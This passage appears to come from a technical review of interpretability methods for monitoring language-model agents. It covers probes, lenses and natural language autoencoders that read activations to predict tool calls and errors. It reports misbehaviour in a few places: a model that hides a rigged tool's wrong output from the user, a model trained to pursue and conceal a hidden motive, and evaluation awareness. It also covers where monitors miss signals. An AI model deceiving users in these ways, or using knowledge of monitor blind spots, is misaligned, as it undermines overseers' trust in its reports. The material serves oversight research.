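- which animal would appear in a story, and which option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
- whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's stance on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes beat chance on all six properties, even on prompts from a different dataset. They predicted length and number of steps most accurately in the middle layers. The animal and the chosen option were easiest to read in later layers, while the last two properties were about equally easy to read in all layers after the first few.

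A probe can beat chance without detecting a decision, though, because the prompt itself may give clues to the response. A longer maths problem tends to need more steps, and a story's first sentence may suggest an animal. If a model usually picks the right option, a probe that detects the right option will also predict the model's choice. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the model uses any of the information these probes detect to write its response.

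#### Length

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe on all layers at the last prompt token to predict the number of tokens in the response. They compared it with a stricter baseline, the median response length for each dataset, which is the best single guess. The table gives average errors for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Error of the median guess (tokens) | Error of the probe (tokens) | Ratio |
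|---|---|---|---|
| Counting down from a given number | 150.2 | 5.3 | 0.04 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 204.2 | 117.2 | 0.57 |
| OpenThoughts (long reasoning) | 212.2 | 141.7 | 0.67 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 166.3 | 115.3 | 0.69 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 58.7 | 42.3 | 0.72 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 57.9 | 44.2 | 0.76 |

The probe predicts the response's length almost exactly when the prompt fixes it, and roughly otherwise. On GSM8K, a regression given only the question's text had an error of 50.5 tokens, so the question's wording accounts for about half of the probe's improvement.

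Sampling also limits how accurate any such estimate can be. When the researchers drew ten new responses to each GSM8K question, the length of each differed by 34.8 tokens on average from the median of the other nine. If we take that as the lowest realistic error, the probe achieved

$$\frac{58.7 - 42.3}{58.7 - 34.8} \approx 69\%$$

of the possible improvement. The estimate also improved as the model wrote. On GSM8K, a probe that read every new token had an average error of 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for counting down from the initial prediction. Merzouk and colleagues excluded responses that reached a limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of the OpenThoughts data, so the results say little about very long answers.

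*One Token Away from Collapse* (2026) reports much better predictions. A linear probe at the last prompt token, about halfway through the network, explained 51% to 94% of the variation in response length across five instruction-tuned models. But the 120 prompts were 40 requests in three versions. Two versions banned either commas or the word "the", which made responses much shorter, so a probe could predict length well just by detecting the ban.

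#### Choices and exact content

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present evidence against detailed early plans. On 12 tasks, they trained small nonlinear decoders to predict a model's final answer from each token of its reasoning, starting with the first. Accuracy was highest in layers between the middle and the end of the network, and they focused on layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B and layer 21 of 28 in a smaller model they had trained on the tasks.

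How early the answer appeared depended on the task. For commonsense and general-knowledge questions, the first few tokens already gave a useful prediction, though it was less accurate than the model's own answer without reasoning. In the parity task, the model had to decide whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. With one position left to count, the decoder gave the correct answer a probability of 0.51 in both models, about the same as guessing. After the last position, the probability rose to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the smaller model.

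If agents behave the same way, a reading at the last prompt token may reveal an answer that repeats a single tool result, but not one the model still has to work out from several.

Xu and colleagues also found that early tokens predicted reasoning length poorly on most tasks. Parity was an exception because its reasoning grows with the length of the input, which is available to the model. These results are compatible with those of Merzouk and colleagues, who studied responses much shorter than Qwen3-32B's reasoning, which averaged more than 7,000 tokens.

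Exact numbers are also hard to read. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes probes trained to recover one digit from the activation at the last prompt token of a maths problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, probes trained on more than 45,000 questions were correct 23–29% of the time in layers 7 to 21 and 52% of the time at the last layer, compared with 10% by chance. Probes that compared pairs of nearly identical prompts did much better, so some of the difficulty comes from how the probe decodes the activation.

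#### Distance

Probes can predict an answer's wording only a few tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested linear probes that predicted the token $k$ places ahead in ordinary text, counting a prediction as correct if the true token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily as $k$ grew, and at $k = 8$ the probes did no better at any layer than a baseline that used only token frequencies. In the reasoning that Xu and colleagues studied, the smaller model's top-five accuracy was above 50% for only the next two tokens, except on tasks with a very regular structure.

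A property of the whole answer doesn't fade in the same way. Dong and colleagues probed for the choice of animal and the correctness of an answer throughout the response. Probe accuracy started high, dropped in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret the dip as a shift to more local, word-by-word writing. But they used probes trained on other positions, which can fail on a mid-sentence token even if the information is still there.

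Two studies show why researchers should test these claims by intervening. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) examines prompts where the model has to write "a" or "an" before a noun it has not yet produced. Strengthening features for the upcoming noun improved the model's choice and switching them off worsened it, but smaller models rarely had such features. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) only partly replicated a well-known experiment on how models plan rhymes. Its interventions had the same pattern of effects in open models as in the original experiment, but no probe detected the planned word at the line break where the original had found it.

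### A calculator that returned the wrong number

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a case with an actual tool result. A user asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem using a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that users could not see tool outputs and told the model to report results accurately. The model answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

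To see what happened inside the model, the researchers applied a natural language autoencoder (NLA) token by token at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. An NLA is a pair of models trained to describe an activation in text and rebuild it from the description. The researchers also built an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

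| Part of the conversation | Finding |
|---|---|
| The user's problem | Features for a number ending in 91 |
| The tool's result, 492 | A feature for a number ending in 92 |
| Last prompt token before the answer | No reference to deception in the NLA's text |
| The reported answer, 491 | References to deception and to an incorrect result |

The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the misreported answer, so a researcher who read just the last prompt token would have had no warning that the model was about to misreport the tool's result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote the number and had not planned to deceive the user.

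A perfect probe for the usual correctness labels would not have caught this error either, because 491 is the right solution to the problem. The model's mistake was reporting 491 as the tool's result, so a probe would need labels for whether the answer agrees with the tool's output.

A reading at the last prompt token would also have missed where 491 came from. The features for a number ending in 91 were active on the user's problem, so the model had computed the last two digits of the answer before the tool ran. In the attribution graph, the tool's result also influenced the final answer, but less than this earlier computation did. This supports the NLA's account that the model worked out 491 in advance and returned to it when answering.

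The graph doesn't test the claim about deception, which is based only on the NLA's text. NLAs often get details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise giving more weight to claims that recur across several tokens, but these references appeared at only one. Their absence at the last prompt token is weak evidence that the model had no plan, since the NLA read a single layer and may omit information in the activation.

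## Reading during reasoning, over several tokens and after the call is written

When a model reasons before it acts, a reading at the last prompt token is only a forecast of the action, because the reasoning comes between the two. Researchers can instead read a token during the reasoning, at its end or in the finished call, and they can average over several tokens.

### Positions in a reasoning trace

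Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a reasoning model decides to call a tool before it starts to reason. They had two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, write complete responses and recorded whether each one called a tool. They then ran the finished text through the model again and collected activations at nine positions. Because of causal attention, this gives the same activations as reading during generation. The positions included:

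- the last prompt token, just before the reasoning
- the first reasoning token
- several points between 5% and 75% of the way through the reasoning
- the last reasoning token
- the first token after the reasoning

For each position, they trained a separate linear probe at roughly every fourth layer to predict whether the response would call a tool. They used prompts from When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark. The BFCL prompts included some requests that the available tools could handle and some that they couldn't.

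At the last prompt token, the best layer had an AUROC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. In Qwen3-4B, the best layer was layer 20 of 36. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the scores dropped, but they then recovered and were close to 1 by the last reasoning token. A third model, GPT-OSS-20B, followed the same pattern.

Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that the scores drop because reasoning introduces uncertainty. The drop may also come from the variety of tokens being read. The last prompt token is the same in every prompt, but a token 5% of the way into the reasoning may be a comma, a verb or part of a tool's name, so its activation varies for many reasons unrelated to the decision. The model can still access the earlier information through attention.

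A live monitor couldn't use these percentage positions, because nobody knows where 5% falls until the reasoning ends. It would have to read at fixed token counts or at recognisable points such as sentence ends.

The probes at the last prompt token and the last reasoning token made the same prediction more than 80% of the time. Two unrelated predictors that each answered "call" 57% of the time, the share of When2Call questions where calling a tool is correct, would agree by chance on $0.57^2 + 0.43^2 \approx 51\%$ of questions. When the probes disagreed, either the early probe was wrong about what the model was going to do or the model's decision changed during reasoning, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

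### Early decisions and predictable prompts

Clues in the prompt could explain these scores even if the model had not decided early, as they could for the probes on final responses. In one When2Call example, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Most people could predict from the prompt alone that a sensible model will decline.

The prompts in both benchmarks contain clues to whether the model will call a tool. Some When2Call prompts list no tools. The BFCL prompts come from two collections, one where the tool suits the request and one where it doesn't, so a classifier that compared the words of the request with the tool description might do well. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't compare their probes with a classifier trained only on the text. In Kazei's work on refusals, that comparison removed much of the probe's apparent advantage.

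Repeated runs of the same prompt would be a stricter test. They all have the same activation at the last prompt token, so if only some end in a call, the difference arises during the reasoning or at the action itself.

The researchers also used steering to test whether the early signal affects the action. Their steering vector was the average last-prompt-token activation for responses with a tool call minus the average for responses without one. The table shows the share of decisions that changed at the strongest setting, on 100 held-out examples per direction.

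| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Another table in the paper lists the first figure as 45%. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true/false task changed no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction.

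The researchers applied the vector both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated the response, so the vector could have influenced the reasoning as well as the token that opened the call. The results show that the direction affects the action, but not that the model's state before reasoning determines it. Qwen3-4B's larger effects with reasoning on would fit an influence that builds up over many tokens. A test of early decisions would apply the vector only at the last prompt token.

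The lengths of the unsteered responses suggest that steering may mostly have changed decisions that the prompt left open. In all eight combinations of model, benchmark and steering direction, the model's unsteered reasoning was longer on the examples where steering changed the decision. For example, when the researchers induced calls in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the unsteered reasoning averaged 420 tokens for the examples that changed and 158 for those that didn't.

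The written reasoning was a poor guide to what had caused a steered call. Two judge models compared the steered and unsteered responses and sorted the differences into six categories. For Qwen3-4B on When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 induced calls. In 53 of those, the steered response invented a fact, a default value or a user's intention to support the call. In the "Baby Shark" example, where the probe had put the probability of a call at 0.16, the steered model concluded in its reasoning that it should set the volume to 100.

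Esakkiraja and colleagues interpret this as the model justifying a decision it has already made. But the vector was active throughout the reasoning, so it may have produced the justification directly. Their results are good evidence that, on these benchmarks, a tendency to call a tool is usually readable before reasoning begins, but weaker evidence that reasoning has little effect on the choice. In Xu and colleagues' parity task, where the model had to compute the answer step by step, the answer became readable only at the end.

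### Averaging a window of tokens

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) averaged activations over the last 32 tokens before each of an agent's actions, at six layers of GPT-OSS-20B and four of Gemma 3 27B. They passed each average through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. A linear probe then used selected features from all of these layers to predict whether the step required a tool.

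The labels came from the next action in recorded agent runs, so they describe what the recorded agent did, not what GPT-OSS or Gemma needed or chose. About half the steps involved a tool call.

| Model | Probe on sparse features | Probe on averaged activations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.3% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 81.0% |

The sparse features therefore lower accuracy by 6.5 to 9.6 percentage points. Tatsat and Shater keep them because a person can inspect which features led to a warning. Of the 20 most important features for GPT-OSS, 13 came from the deepest of the six layers, and Gemma's came mainly from its two deepest. The researchers also set the top ten GPT-OSS features to zero on ten test steps, which reversed four of the probe's predictions. The language model's own run didn't change, so this tests only what the probe uses.

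When GPT-OSS acted on the test steps, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. The sparse-feature probe flagged about 75% of those failures and 74% of all steps that required a tool, so it was about equally accurate whether or not the model made the call. This makes the probe useful for catching missed calls, but it suggests that the probe detects what the step requires and gives little information about what the model is about to do.

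Without retraining, the probe was correct on 87.7% of steps in multi-turn BFCL conversations for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma. The published error rates imply that about 88% of those steps required a tool, so always answering "needed" would have matched the GPT-OSS result and beaten the Gemma one.

#### When averaging helps

Whether averaging helps depends on how many tokens carry the signal. Suppose that $k$ of the $n$ tokens in a window differ by $d$ between calls and answers, and that every token also has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A single token with the signal has a signal-to-noise ratio of $d/\sigma$. Averaging shrinks the difference to $kd/n$ and the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio becomes

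$$\frac{kd/n}{\sigma/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{k}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{d}{\sigma}$$

Averaging over $n = 32$ tokens improves the signal-to-noise ratio only if at least six of them carry the signal. The ratio rises to 5.7 times its single-token value if all 32 carry it, and falls to 18% of that value if only the last one does. Real gains are likely to be smaller because neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so their noise isn't independent.

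With reasoning off, Qwen3's template supplies the last nine tokens of the prompt. A 32-token window would also include the final 23 tokens of the user's message, or of a tool's result on a later turn. Those tokens can't attend to anything after them, so some of their activations reflect an incomplete request.

Averaging also blurs timing. If a signal appears at one token in the reasoning and stays on, a single-token reading detects it immediately, but a running average over 32 tokens takes 16 tokens to reach half its full value. If the model starts its tool call before then, the warning may come too late. The average doesn't show which token first carried the signal.

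This matters less between separate steps. In one run from Tatsat and Shater's data, the predicted probability that a tool was needed was 0.63 when the user asked for a company's earnings schedule, then fell to 0.16 and 0.04 at the next two steps. This is only one case, but it shows that a 32-token average can change quickly once new text fills the window.

#### A few tokens before the end

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (Bianco and Shiller, 2026) found that some information was easier to read shortly before the last token than at it. Gemma-2-9B-it had to choose a number from 1 to 3 and would score that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 also brought a stated amount of pain, and in others, choosing 2 brought pleasure. The researchers tried to recover the stated intensity from each of the last five tokens.

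For pleasure, a probe on the residual stream explained 64% of the variation in intensity at the last token and 81% one token earlier. For pain, it explained 65% at the last token and 71% three tokens earlier. The correlation between the direction separating pain from pleasure and the digits' scores was also strongest at the second-to-last token.

This is weak evidence for preferring an earlier token. Bianco and Shiller scored the probes on the prompts they had trained them on, and each numerical scale had only ten levels. Searching five positions instead of one also raises the best score by chance. The analysis stopped after 16 of the model's 42 layers, or 38% of the depth. In the related Gemma 3 models, the choice between tools had barely reached the last token by 40% of the depth. Replacing the last token's state after the 16th layer with the average state from pain or pleasure prompts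 did not change the model's preference between the digits. This also suggests that the decision reaches that token later.

#### Averages over the prompt and the response

Averaging works differently for tokens the model writes itself. Wang, Isola and Cheung (*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, 2026) prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes described by 1,024 image captions. They used a separate vision model to measure how similar the images were, then tested whether captions of similar images had similar activations in Qwen3-14B.

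The average over 128 generated tokens matched the vision model better than any single token did. Averaging prompt tokens did no better than using the best tokens near the end of the prompt, and the match was much weaker (0.184, compared with 0.410 for generated tokens). Averaging across layers did about as well as the best single layer.

This experiment measured how well activations represent a scene, which is a property of the whole response. A decision to call a tool may depend on only a few tokens, so the result doesn't show that averaging would help predict that decision. The result does suggest treating prompt and response tokens separately.

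The researchers also found that activations changed in recognisable phases as Qwen3 wrote, but the phases disappeared when it processed another model's text. A probe trained on one model's activations as it reads another model's transcripts may therefore work less well on the first model's own reasoning. Tatsat and Shater trained their probes on recorded agent runs, so the probes could have this problem.

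### After the call is written

An activation read at the end of a written call can reflect every argument, and software can still block the call. But the model has already taken time to write the call, and must write another if the software returns it for correction.

The software also has to feed the last token back into the model to obtain its activation. A model generates a closing bracket from the activation at the token before it, so if generation stops at the bracket, the bracket's own activation hasn't been computed yet. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* avoids this by running each finished call through the model a second time.

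#### Combining three parts of the call

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, read final-layer activations at three parts of the call: the first token of the tool's name, all the argument tokens and the closing delimiter. They averaged the argument tokens and joined the three resulting vectors:

$$z = \left[\,h_{\text{name}}^{(L)};\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t \in \text{args}} h_t^{(L)};\ h_{\text{end}}^{(L)}\right]$$

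Here $k$ is the number of argument tokens. A small neural network used $z$ to predict whether the call differed from a reference call in its tool or arguments. The network's stated input size matches one activation rather than three, so the tested version may have compressed or averaged the parts.

The classifier was right on 86% of calls by GPT-OSS-20B, 74% by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 73% by Llama-3.1-8B. Running the model three times and flagging calls that differed was right about 94% of the time, but took more computation.

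These accuracies are hard to compare. The precision and recall published for repeated runs imply that 11% to 24% of the calls were wrong, depending on the model, while the classifier's figures imply that half or more were wrong. The two methods may have been tested on data with different proportions of wrong calls, or the paper may have averaged the classifier's scores over correct and incorrect calls. On a poster about the same work, Healy and colleagues report that combining information from the whole sequence consistently outperformed using single tokens, but they give no figures.

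Noël, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Optimal Hallucination Detector for Agentic Tool Calls Depend on Model Scale?*, tested the same three parts at eight layers in seven models. Calls based on the same template never appeared in both the training and test data. The AUROC was 0.85 to 0.97, compared with at most 0.67 for the probabilities of the call's tokens in the five models where these were tested. A model can therefore write a wrong call confidently, with token probabilities that barely reveal the error.

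On harder BFCL tasks with several calls or several tools to choose from, the AUROC was 0.90 for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.80 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.68 for Llama-3.1-8B (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.83). On the easier data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.85 in one sample and 0.92 in another. Noël and colleagues recommend different detectors for models of different sizes, but many of the differences between detectors are no larger than the 0.07 difference between those two samples.

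#### One token at the end

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses only the last token of the call, at every fifth layer. It tests 18 models on 750 BFCL tasks each and trains probes on the models that got more than 80% of the tasks right. For most of these models, the AUROC was above 0.80 across most layers. Scores peaked in the middle to late layers, so the final layer, which Healy and colleagues used, may not be the best.

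A probe with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 90% of wrong calls, probes also flagged 50–60% of correct calls on models with about 8 billion parameters, and about 34% on models with 70 billion. Qwen3-8B got 112 in every 1,000 calls wrong. Assuming a 55% false-alarm rate, the probe would catch 101 of those and also flag 488 correct calls, so only 17% of its warnings would be right. That may be acceptable if a warning triggers a quick automatic check, but probably not if a person has to approve each flagged call.

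The programming language of the task may explain much of the AUROC. Qwen3-8B got about 96% of Python tasks right but only 60% of Java tasks and 62% of JavaScript tasks. Those two languages account for 150 of the 750 tasks and 59 of the model's 84 errors. A rule that flagged every Java and JavaScript task, without reading an activation, would catch 59 of the 84 wrong calls (70%) and flag 91 of the 666 correct ones (14%). For a yes-or-no rule like this, the AUROC is the average of the share of errors it catches and the share of correct calls it leaves alone:

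$$\frac{0.70 + 0.86}{2} = 0.78$$

The same rule would score 0.77 for Llama-3.3-70B. A probe with an AUROC just above 0.80 may therefore add little to knowing the language.

The study also trained probes on one group of error types and tested them on another. One group contained wrong values, missing parameters and unreadable syntax, and the other contained wrong data types, invented names and unnecessary calls. Many probes still scored above 0.75 on the unseen group. This could mean they detect incorrectness in general, as the study suggests, but Java and JavaScript tasks may produce more errors of both kinds, in which case the probes could be detecting the programming language instead. Testing within a single language would help tell these explanations apart.

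Results also depend on the errors a model tends to make. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.90 to 0.95, compared with 0.72 to 0.83 for a version of the same base model trained for tool use. But 79% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's errors were arguments of the wrong data type, which ordinary code can often catch. A probe is more useful for catching an argument that has the right type but the wrong value, such as a payment of 500 when the user asked for 50.

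### Error signals before and after the call

The gap between the two closest tool vectors (each tool's average activation) partly predicts some errors before the model writes the tool's name. The table compares that signal with the ones available after the call.

| Signal | When it is available | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two closest tool vectors | Before the tool's name | 0.61–0.78 |
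| Probe on the last token of the call | After the call | Above 0.80 for most models and layers |
| Classifier on three parts of the call, simpler tasks | After the call | 0.85–0.97 |
| Classifier on three parts of the call, harder tasks | After the call | 0.68–0.90 |

The later signals are generally stronger, but these studies used different benchmark tasks, models, definitions of an error and amounts of training. The gap needs only a few example requests for each tool, whereas the probes learn from hundreds of calls labeled as correct or incorrect. To measure the benefit of waiting, researchers would have to train the same type of probe on activations from before and after the same calls.

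Reading later should help most with a call's arguments. At the last prompt token, a small gap between two tools' scores can show that they are close competitors, but not that the model will later write the wrong date. A reading before the call can still identify the right tool when the model fails to name it. An older abstract of *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* reports that in base models, which have had no instruction training, activations identified the correct tool on 69–82% of BFCL requests, while the models' own output named it on only 2–10%. Software could therefore compare the tool read from the activations with the one in the finished call, and check the call if they differ.

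### Sampling tokens at random

Decoding every token of a long response with a slow method takes too long, so researchers sometimes read a random sample. This can miss information that appears only briefly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When they read 50 random tokens from a response, they missed awareness that the model had stated openly in a short region of the text.

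If $m$ of a response's $N$ tokens carry a signal, the chance that $s$ random tokens miss all of them is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^{s}$$

If a signal appears in 20 of 2,000 tokens, a sample of 50 tokens will miss it about 60% of the time. If it appears in 100 tokens, the chance drops to about 8%. Both figures assume that the decoder detects the signal whenever it reads a token that carries it.

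Evenly spaced readings work better than random ones when the signal occupies one continuous stretch. Reading every 20th token of a 2,000-token response takes 100 readings and always lands in any stretch of 20 tokens, whereas 100 random tokens would miss it about 36% of the time. Searching the written text first and then reading the tokens around relevant passages takes even less compute, but it finds only what the model has put into words.

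Reading more tokens also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a decoder wrongly reports a signal at 1% of tokens, and its errors are independent, 50 readings will produce at least one false report about 39% of the time. Averaging the 50 readings would reduce this problem but would also dilute a real signal that appears at only one token.

### What each extraction point can reveal

The table lists the main extraction points in the order an agent reaches them. "Available" means that the activation can depend on the information, though a decoder may not be able to recover it. The last column assumes that the software waits for a complete call before running it.

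| Extraction point | Available | Not yet available | Can software still stop the action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the last prompt tokens | The prompt, with some tokens seeing only part of it | The response | Yes |
| Last prompt token, reasoning on | The whole prompt | The reasoning and anything it changes | Yes, before the reasoning starts |
| Last prompt token, reasoning off | The whole prompt | The tool's name and arguments, or the rest of the answer | Yes, before the call starts |
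| Token within the reasoning | The prompt and the reasoning so far | Later reasoning, which may change the action | Yes |
| Last reasoning token | The prompt and all the reasoning | The written call or answer | Yes, but only just before it starts |
| First token of the tool's name | The start of the name, which several tools may share | The rest of the name and the arguments | Yes |
| Last token of the call | The tool's full name and all its arguments | The tool's result | Yes, if the check finishes before the call runs |
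| Last prompt token after the tool's result | The call and its result | The wording of the answer, or the next call | No for the completed call; yes for what follows |
| Token just before a verdict or number in the answer | The answer so far | The verdict or number itself | Yes, if the user hasn't yet seen the answer |

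## How the decoder limits what can be seen

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions about the same token depending on which decoder they use. Ding and Zhang, for example, used a linear probe to recover an answer that the logit lens missed. When a decoder finds nothing, either the activation doesn't contain the information or the decoder can't extract it.

Suppose a model needs a tool when exactly one of two conditions holds, and its activation contains a number for each condition, +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't. The product of the two numbers is −1 when the model needs a tool and +1 when it doesn't. A linear probe can only add the numbers with weights, so it classifies at most three of the four combinations correctly, even though the activation contains enough information to classify them all. A decoder that can multiply the numbers would classify all four correctly even if the model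 never combined them itself, so a more powerful decoder can report a conclusion the model never reached.

### Inputs, training and outputs

| Decoder | Input | Training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One activation from a fixed layer | Labeled activations, with a new probe for each layer and property | A score for one property |
| Logit lens | One activation from any layer | None (the tuned lens learns a correction for each layer) | A score for every token in the vocabulary |
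| Natural language autoencoder (NLA) | One activation from a fixed layer | Describing activations in text and rebuilding them from it | A description of up to about 500 tokens |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Questions with known answers, at several depths | An answer in text |

A probe has to be trained separately for each layer because the same property can lie along different directions at different depths. The logit lens needs no training, but it can express an activation only as scores for possible next tokens. The first layers contain little that can be expressed this way, and even the tuned lens mostly returned common words when applied to the output of Pythia's first layer.

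The lens can also miss a decision in the middle of the network. At the peak layers of the tool-vector experiments, the part of the edit outside the tools' output weights still switched nearly all the calls that the full edit switched. That part doesn't affect how the lens ranks the tools at that layer, even though it changes the model's choice.

A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, approximates the remaining layers with their average Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at one layer affect the final state. It still outputs a score for each token, and an average can't capture how the later layers process a particular prompt.

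### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA learns to describe activations without labels for what they contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation.

1. The original model, which stays unchanged, processes some text. The researchers record the activation $h$ at one token and one layer, and scale it to length 1.
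2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. Software multiplies the activation by a constant and puts it in place of one token's starting vector.
3. The verbaliser generates a description $z$, usually four or five short passages.
4. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, processes the description. A learned matrix and bias turn its state at the last token into an estimate of $h$.
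5. The software measures the squared distance between the estimate and $h$. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this error, and reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to produce descriptions with a low error.

The reconstruction loss is the average error, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares it with the error of always returning the mean activation $\bar h$:

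$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's estimate. If using the mean activation as the estimate gives an average error of 0.50 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.50 = 0.7$. The NLAs in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss doesn't require readable text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. This step already gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. To check for a hidden code in the finished NLAs, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The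 FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A high fraction of variance explained (FVE) doesn't guarantee that a description includes the decision a researcher wants to read. If the direction that separates tool calls from answers accounts for 1% of the variance, a description can leave it out and still reach an FVE of 0.99. At an FVE of 0.7, a description could omit features that account for much more of the variance.

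Compute also limits where researchers can use an NLA. It generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which is practical for only the last prompt token. Reading every token of the longest telecom prompt in Gong and colleagues' experiments (15,690 tokens) would require generating almost eight million.

### One concept at two depths

An NLA reads one layer, and which layer it reads can change what its text contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score responses during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why.

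The researchers trained an NLA on a layer just before the midpoint of this model and applied it to nine prompts, at the "Assistant" token before the reply. The descriptions mentioned reward-model bias and sometimes named the Oxford study, even when the prompt was a general question about hidden goals. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network often mentioned individual biases, but not the concept that connected them.

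The later activations may not contain the concept. If so, the difference comes from the layer, and a better decoder at two-thirds of the depth wouldn't help. Earlier work on the same model, using a different decoder, also found the concept near the midpoint and not in later layers.

However, the midpoint NLA began as a copy of the modified Haiku, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented study. It could have supplied the study's name after detecting something vaguer in the activation. The descriptions still helped an automated auditor look for the hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor succeeded in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The auditor had no access to the documents that had taught Haiku the motive.

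### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the model uses what an NLA describes by editing the description of a planned rhyme. The first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's text at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor. This gave two estimates, $\hat h_{\text{orig}}$ and $\hat h_{\text{edit}}$, with difference $\Delta = \hat h_{\text{edit}} - \hat h_{\text{orig}}$.

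They used these estimates to change the activation at the line break in two ways:

$$\text{adding: } h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert} \qquad\qquad \text{replacing: } \lVert h\rVert\frac{\hat h_{\text{edit}}}{\lVert\hat h_{\text{edit}}\rVert}$$

In Opus 4.6, adding the difference changed the rhyme about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the activation did not change the rhyme. In Haiku 3.5, replacing the activation consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

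Replacing the activation is the stricter test because it discards everything the description left out. Adding the difference between two reconstructions keeps the original activation and cancels any error they share. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the weak results in Opus: the plan may matter more at another layer, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may be too inaccurate. The success in Haiku fits the first explanation but doesn't establish it, since both the model and the layer changed. Repeating the replacement with NLAs at several layers of Opus would separate the effect of the layer from that of the model.

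### Asking an activation oracle

An activation oracle is also a trained copy of the model under study, but its training uses questions with known answers. Some questions are about a model that has been given special instructions, such as to play a pirate. Others are yes-or-no classifications, such as whether a text is positive. In a third kind, the oracle predicts the text before or after the token that produced the activation.

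The original method adds the activations at placeholder tokens in an early layer of the oracle, and the oracle's prompt specifies which layer they came from. Training covers three depths, so one oracle can read layers 9, 18 and 27 of Qwen3-8B. But most of that model's call vector has not formed by layer 18, so an oracle's failure to predict a call from that layer is weak evidence about layer 27.

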